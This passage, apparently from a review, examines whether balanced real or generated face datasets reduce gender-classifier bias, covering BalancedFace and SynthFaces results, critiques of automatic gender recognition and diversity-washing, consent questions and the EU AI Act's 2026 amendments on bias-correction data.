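| Black men | 92.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| East Asian men | 70.1 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Indian men | 89.0 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Southeast Asian men | 65.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Mean of the ten groups | 78.5 | 75.0 | 76.1 |

Accuracy on Black women was 17 points higher with BalancedFace than with UTKFace, and 7 points higher than with FairFace. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 55.0% to 71.5%. No method with generated faces improved accuracy for the worst group as much on UTKFace at the 90% ratio, though the two experiments balance different attributes and start from different baselines.

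#### Raising the worst or lowering the best

With BalancedFace, accuracy is more equal across groups partly because it fell for the groups where it had been highest. Among women, the gap between the best and worst racial groups shrank from 19.5 points with FairFace to 8.9 with BalancedFace. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points for Black women and fell by 3.5 for East Asian women, so about a third of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy for the best group.

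Whether the ten groups gained or lost overall depends on the baseline. Compared with FairFace, six groups gained a total of 19.2 points and four lost a total of 8.2. Compared with UTKFace, four groups gained a total of 28.9 points and six lost a total of 53.3, including losses of 4.5 points for White women, 7.2 for East Asian women and 19 for Black men.

The losses for Black men help to explain the gain for Black women. With men and women weighted equally, the UTKFace classifier was right on 73.8% of Black faces and the BalancedFace classifier on 72.8%, so the new classifier is no better at telling Black men and women apart. It has mostly stopped labelling Black faces "man" by default, which is a useful change because the old errors fell almost entirely on women. But changing the proportions of the training set would produce this effect, and reweighting might have done the same. Accuracy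 on Black faces did rise compared with FairFace, from 70.4% to 72.8%.

The results by age are weaker. Among women aged 60 to 69, accuracy was 63.2% with BalancedFace, 57.9% with FairFace and 68.0% with UTKFace. Among children aged three to nine, accuracy with BalancedFace was 80.2% for girls but 54.8% for boys, so the classifier still labels nearly half of these boys as girls despite balanced training data.

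#### Three models, apparently three test sets

These comparisons assume that the three classifiers were tested on equally difficult photographs, which is probably false. Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset separately, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and describe no shared test set. The results by age also suggest that each classifier was tested only on its own dataset. They include no figures for the UTKFace and FairFace classifiers on people aged 0–2 or over 70, which a test on BalancedFace's photographs would have provided.

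A difference between columns may therefore come from the test photographs rather than the training data. Since BalancedFace draws heavily on UTKFace and FairFace, a test set taken from it should be of roughly intermediate difficulty. If only the test photographs had changed, most of its scores would fall between the other two, but only the scores for white men and Indian men do. Scores for Black women, Indian women, East Asian men and Southeast Asian men were higher with BalancedFace than with either alternative, and scores for the other four groups were lower than with either. So the training data probably raised some scores and lowered others, but by how much is uncertain.

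Augmentation could also have inflated the gains. If Bahiru and colleagues split the dataset after adding altered copies, some test photographs would have near-duplicates in the training set. The smallest groups needed the most copies, so their measured accuracy would rise most. Testing all three classifiers on the same unaltered photographs would remove both doubts.

Using a better classifier may matter more than balancing the training data. Ramachandran and Rattani's baseline, trained on FairFace without generated variants, correctly classified 89.7% of Black women. The BalancedFace classifier, which was mostly frozen during training, correctly classified 72.1%. The two were tested on different photographs, but the 17.6-point gap is larger than either of BalancedFace's gains for Black women.

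BalancedFace also requires real photographs of every group and permission to use them. Generated faces are most attractive when such photographs aren't available. Bahiru and colleagues didn't include generated faces in their test, so they couldn't compare the effects of filling the same gaps with real and generated faces.

### Evidence from face recognition

Researchers have tested balanced generated faces more often in face recognition than in gender classification. The results bear only indirectly on gender classification, because recognition models are trained on identity labels rather than gender labels. If a prompt for a woman produces a man, the image is still a valid example of a person for a recognition model, but its gender label is wrong. If two near-identical images of a man are labelled as different people, a recognition model is trained to tell them apart. For a gender classifier,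 the same images are redundant but correctly labelled.

Jain and colleagues trained gender classifiers and face recognition models on racially balanced faces generated with StyleGAN2. They report better performance and less bias in gender classification, though the gains over real photographs alone were small. The generated faces also improved recognition models, even when the real training data was BUPT-BalancedFace, which already has equal numbers of people from each racial group.

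Recognition accuracy also depends on how many people a dataset contains and how many images it has of each, so a comparison of two datasets of different sizes is weak evidence about their generators. Idiap's *FairFaceGen* avoids this problem when comparing Flux.1-dev with Stable Diffusion 3.5, because each generated half of its about 22,000 invented people, using prompts balanced across age, race and gender. Several other generators then produce more images of each person. A similar design would suit gender classification, where studies often change the generator, the number of images and the training method at once.

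Karpukhin and colleagues trained models on SynthFaces to generate pictures of a particular person, recognise faces, and answer questions about a person's age, race and gender. They report more equal results across groups in all three tasks, with useful overall performance. Question answering is the closest of the three to gender classification, but in that test they scored each model on images from its own generated domain, so they didn't measure transfer to real photographs. A model that had learned patterns specific to the generator, such as a similar style of make-up on all women, would do well on this test and could still fail on real women.

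## Gender labels, consent and the law

The studies described so far aim to reduce a gender classifier's mistakes on the groups it misclassifies most often. Some researchers object to this aim because they think a program shouldn't infer gender from a face. Others argue that generated faces only appear to solve the problems of diversity and consent. European Union law now also limits which data a developer may use to correct bias.

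### Should a program infer gender?

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on automatic gender recognition from seven leading journals and conferences. About 95% of them treated gender as having two categories, 72% as unchangeable, and 60% as a matter of physical features. These assumptions fail for many transgender people, whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth, and for non-binary people, who are not simply men or women.

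A classifier that can only answer "male" or "female" is wrong about every non-binary person, however balanced its training data. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) evaluated five commercial services on Instagram photographs of people who had stated their own gender, and none could classify non-binary genders. Binary answers can also be inconsistent, and the University of Colorado (2019) reported that two systems disagreed about Scheuerman, who is a man.

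The usual tests can't detect much of a classifier's misgendering because their labels record perceived gender. If annotators label a trans man as a woman and the classifier does the same, the test counts the answer as correct. Worst-group accuracy could reach 100% even if the classifier misgendered many of the people in the test.

Keyes cites a study that compared a commercial classifier's answers with people's own descriptions of themselves. The study looked for words such as "mother" or "husband" in Twitter profiles and ran the classifier on the profile pictures. The classifier agreed with the profile for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. Some pictures may have shown someone else, so some of the disagreements may not have been the classifier's mistakes.

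Researchers have built classifiers with trans people in the training data, but Keyes objects that these still sort people into fixed categories and assume a strong link between gender and appearance. On this view, people know their own gender and nobody else can assign it, so a system that assigns gender without consent cannot be trans-inclusive. Generated faces make this objection harder to answer. A developer could ask the person in a photograph for their gender, but a generated face belongs to nobody, so its label can only come from the prompt or from an onlooker.

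Another response is that trans people are a small part of the population and every classifier makes some mistakes. If they were 1% of a test set, misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. Keyes replies that errors concentrated on one population are discrimination, and that trans people already face similar errors elsewhere. Some papers propose alerting an operator when the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, where a misclassification could lead someone to call the police on a trans person.

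#### The case for fixing existing systems

Keyes advises against building gender classifiers at all. The best argument for improving existing ones is also based on the harm of misgendering. Bahiru and colleagues' UTKFace classifier labelled 45% of Black women as men, and being misgendered by one can hurt or endanger a cisgender woman too. Keyes expects trans women of colour to suffer most from the technology, partly because it has been less accurate on women with darker skin. Better data might therefore help some trans people as well, but tests based on perceived gender wouldn't show whether it did.

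Withdrawing a gender classification product doesn't remove the capability, since a general vision-language model can classify gender from a one-line prompt. Classification errors are therefore still worth measuring and reducing, but that doesn't justify adding gender classification to a service that can do without it. According to VentureBeat, ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day in 2019, although the operator could have asked passengers their gender instead.

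Scheuerman and colleagues want companies to replace gender with specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". Keyes suggests that advertisers use people's interests, and that researchers ask people for their gender. These alternatives remove the need for a balanced gender classifier in many applications. The objection to classifying gender from faces is weakest when the faces are generated, as in audits of image generators, because there is nobody to ask or misgender and the auditor wants to measure perceived gender.

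### How prompts can narrow the categories

A classifier trained with generated faces can learn a narrower range of appearances for men and women than it would from photographs. A prompt for "a man" produces the generator's typical man, with whatever stereotypes it has learned. The developer then labels the image with the word from the prompt, and often filters out images that don't seem to match it.

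Karpukhin and colleagues used a filter that drops faces that don't seem to match their labels. A filter like this removes real mistakes, such as a man labelled "woman", but it may also remove women with short hair or a heavy jaw. If 100 of 1,000 generated women look androgynous, and the filter rejects half of them but only 2% of the others, 50 androgynous women remain out of 932, so their share falls from 10% to 5.4%.

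The narrowing would most affect the groups with the fewest real images, because they get the most generated ones. In the fully balanced UTKFace set, 98% of the images of adult men are generated, so a real man with long hair or soft features might resemble few of the men in the training set. The classifier could then mislabel him, whether or not he is trans. A developer can reduce the risk by prompting for a wide range of hair, clothes and features for both genders, and by having people review the rejected images. The classifier would still have only two gender categories, though each would cover a wider range of appearances.

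### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term *diversity-washing* for adding synthetic data that answers criticism of a dataset only superficially. They became concerned about it when one of them was using software from Synthesis AI to generate faces for testing face recognition systems. The developer had asked for race to vary at random. The first set would have passed a check for gender balance, since it had equal numbers of men and women, but most of the faces were white, and the software lacked options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

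The other example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 computer-generated people. The software built them from scans of 511 real people by changing features such as hair, expression and clothing. Only 30 scans were of Black men, and Black women and several other groups had even fewer. If every scan supplied the same number of faces, those 30 men would account for about 5,900. Full balancing expands UTKFace's 103 real men to a similar number of faces.

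Whitney and Norman call the result statistical diversity without representational diversity. They also worry that a dataset that looks diverse can make a harmful technology seem legitimate. For gender classifiers, this strengthens Keyes's objection, because a company could present balanced training data as proof that its product is fair to everyone.

Their examples show who is missing from the data but don't measure how a classifier trained on it performs. FaceSynthetics also comes from 3D graphics based on 511 people, while a text-to-image model has learned from far more. And in the UTKFace experiment, generated faces greatly raised worst-group accuracy when there were almost no real photographs of adult men and girls. The best defence against diversity-washing is therefore to publish error rates on real photographs for every combination of attributes, instead of the make-up of the training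 set.

### Whose consent?

Builders of generated face datasets say these datasets protect people's privacy. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that large collections of real faces may include people, some of them children, who never agreed to the use of their photographs, and that publishers have withdrawn some collections for this reason. Collecting diverse photographs can itself create this problem. Whitney and Norman cite *Vance v. IBM*, a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law over IBM's "Diversity in Faces" dataset, which used public photographs without written consent.

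To check that SynthFaces doesn't reproduce real people, Karpukhin and colleagues measured the face-recognition distance between each generated identity and the closest one in the sampler's training data. The average was 0.741, where 1 means almost no resemblance, compared with 0.43 for faces made by blending the descriptions of real people. This is good evidence that most of the generated people are new, but a few could be close copies. If 99% of the faces were at a distance of 0.75 and 1% at 0.1, the average would still be 0.74.

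Whitney and Norman are concerned about the people whose photographs trained the generator. SynthFaces is designed to show no real person, but its sampler learned from descriptions of about 50,000 real faces. Someone in that data may have no say in the use of their picture and no way to find out about it. Software that builds faces from 3D scans also relies on real people, and it is often unclear whether they consented.

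Training on generated faces also makes the law harder to enforce. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies that collected data deceptively to delete both the data and the models trained on it. A generator adds another step between the photographs and the classifier, so the FTC would need records of which photographs trained the generator and which generated faces trained the classifier. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had trained a face recognition system on footage from its shops without consent. Whitney and Norman argue that if Rite Aid had used synthetic data, the FTC could have acted only by showing that the system's use was unfair.

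Both sides can be right, because people who don't appear in a dataset may still have had their photographs used to make it without their consent. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025) note in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the risks of synthetic data depend on its connection to collected data. In balancing, that connection varies with the method. Prompting alone needs no photographs from the developer's dataset, though the generator's original training data also raises questions of consent. Clustered DreamBooth trains some models on as few as about 20 photographs, so the faces those models generate depend much more on the photographs of particular people.

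Fine-tuning on a small group can narrow the gap between generated and real faces, but it also raises the risk of reproducing a real person's face. A developer who fine-tunes should run a similarity check like the one for SynthFaces, but report the closest matches as well as the average.

Whitney and Norman consider synthetic data necessary for their own evaluation. They propose keeping better records of where data comes from and having communities make the synthetic data meant to represent them. Making the data themselves would give communities control over how the faces look, but it wouldn't settle the question of consent if they used a generator trained on other people's photographs.

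### The EU's rules on gender classifiers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it with effect from 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

The Act defines a *biometric categorisation system* as one that uses biometric data to assign people to categories. This definition covers most gender classifiers, but it exempts functions that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Article 5 bans systems that categorise individuals biometrically to infer certain traits, including race, political opinions and sexual orientation. Gender isn't on the list, so the ban doesn't cover a system that infers only gender.

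The ban also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer can therefore label photographs by race to check whether a training set is balanced, without breaching this ban, provided the developer obtained the photographs lawfully.

Biometric categorisation falls under point 1 of Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a gender classifier on the EU market will probably count as high-risk. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Training, validation and test data will have to meet the quality criteria in Article 10, and providers will need procedures to detect, prevent and correct harmful bias.

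Classifiers already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining on balanced faces would count as a significant change. If so, a company might have a reason not to retrain an unbalanced classifier. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which covers most of the experiments described above.

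#### Sensitive data as a last resort

Correcting bias often requires what EU law calls special categories of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. An amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Article 4a is already in force, so developers can rely on it before the high-risk requirements begin.

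The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the final text keeps the strict necessity requirement.

A developer who relies on Article 4a must meet all of its conditions. The most important one here is that the bias can't be detected and corrected effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The developer must also record why other data won't suffice, restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends.

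Article 4a doesn't allow a developer to use race-labelled photographs to correct a classifier's bias if generated faces would correct it as well as real ones. If differences between generated and real faces leave the classifier making many errors on real people, the developer has a case for using the photographs. The article doesn't specify how much worse the correction with generated faces must be.

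The answer will probably depend on how many real photographs there are. On UTKFace, generated faces clearly helped only when the scarce groups had almost no real photographs. That experiment balanced age and gender, so it is only a rough guide to balancing by race. But a similar comparison on the developer's own classifier would be strong evidence for the required record.

Showing that generated faces are inadequate can itself require sensitive data. For example, a developer can't show that they fail on Black women without testing on real photographs labelled as showing Black women. Article 4a covers detecting bias as well as correcting it, so it seems to allow such testing where generated test faces wouldn't be reliable. A cautious developer would first try to correct the bias with generated faces, test the result on a small set of real ones, and train on sensitive data only if the correction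 wasn't good enough.

"Synthetic data" may also be less of an alternative than the article implies. Fine-tuning a separate generator for each racial group requires sorting real people's photographs by race, which already uses sensitive data. Prompting a generator without fine-tuning it avoids this but usually leaves a wider gap between generated and real faces.
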